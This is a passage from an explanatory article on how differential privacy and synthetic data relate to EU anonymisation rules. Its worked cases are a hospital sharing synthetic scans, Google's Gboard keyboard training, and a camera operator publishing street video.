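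The hospital can apply the last test by comparing the released data with a version made without one person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well on both, it comes from general patterns and doesn't count against the hospital. This closely resembles differential privacy, which limits how much the two versions can differ no matter whose records are left out. That also suits the rule that anonymization must work for everyone in the dataset.

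The match isn't exact, though. The legal comparison removes everything known to relate to a person, so a guarantee for each scan isn't enough when patients have several scans. The EDPB also asks whether the data would lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person. The hospital must still argue that its ε is small enough to prevent this, which would be hard to do from the formula alone at ε = 10.

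Making synthetic scans also requires a legal basis, because the hospital processes real health data to produce them. DP doesn't provide that basis. The hospital can't rely only on a contract that forbids researchers from identifying patients either, because under the guidelines, contracts supplement technical protection.

These rules may change. The consultation on the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation ran until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A draft from the member states removed that change in February (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). White reported in October that the member states had agreed to keep the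 existing definition, with negotiations still to come (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

In *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview from SYNTHIA, a European project on synthetic health data, Vibeke Binz Vallevik says that synthetic data can very often count as anonymous, depending on how it was made and who has access to other information. Her colleague Serena Elizabeth Marshall says that institutions hesitate to share it without clearer thresholds. Researchers interviewed for SYNTHIA's *Scoping the Landscape* found no agreed way to measure the privacy of medical synthetic data, and recommend using DP where possible.

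### A company training one internal model

A company that needs one model for a known task should usually train it privately on the real data. It already has the data, doesn't need to share them, and can use the whole privacy budget on that model. Google uses private training for language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* describes how phones help train a shared model without sending their raw data to a server. This training has had formal DP guarantees since 2022.

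Google also uses synthetic data in Gboard. In *Synthetic and federated*, published on Google's own site, Xu and Zhang (2025) report that privacy-preserving synthetic data has improved both small and large language models. But Google is not simply replacing a private dataset with a DP copy.

*Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024) describes one version of this process. A public language model selects and rewrites web text to resemble what people type on phones, and writes new conversations. Google pretrains a small model for its keyboard, Gboard, on this text, and applies DP only when it then trains the model on real users' typing. The synthetic text doesn't depend on private messages, so it can't reveal them, but it also can't capture how Gboard users' typing differs from what the public model predicts.

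In another version, user data does influence the synthetic dataset. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write examples of typing errors and their corrections, then gave more weight to the examples most relevant to phone users. The weights depend partly on scores from a small privacy-preserving model and partly on the results of live tests with users. A DP guarantee for the small model would cover its scores, but the test results would need separate protection.

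Gboard therefore combines synthetic data with private training. A company can train a model on synthetic text first, then use its privacy budget to teach it what only the real data contain.

### A camera operator publishing a short video

An operator who wants to publish a few seconds of street video has to alter the original. A private classifier doesn't produce a video, and a generator would need far more footage and would not show what really happened.

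DP-Pix can hide a small detail such as a distant licence plate, but hiding a whole person takes so much noise that little of the figure remains. In that case, it is simpler to cover the person with a block of a fixed colour in every frame. The colour doesn't depend on the pixels underneath, so the block reveals nothing about them, though its position and movement still show where the person went.

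Covering only the face may not be enough. The EDPB gives the example of a street camera that shows many people in black suits and many people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. That combination identifies the person within the scene, so the operator may need to cover the whole figure and the dog. If viewers only need to know how busy the street was, the operator could publish a noisy count of pedestrians instead of the video.
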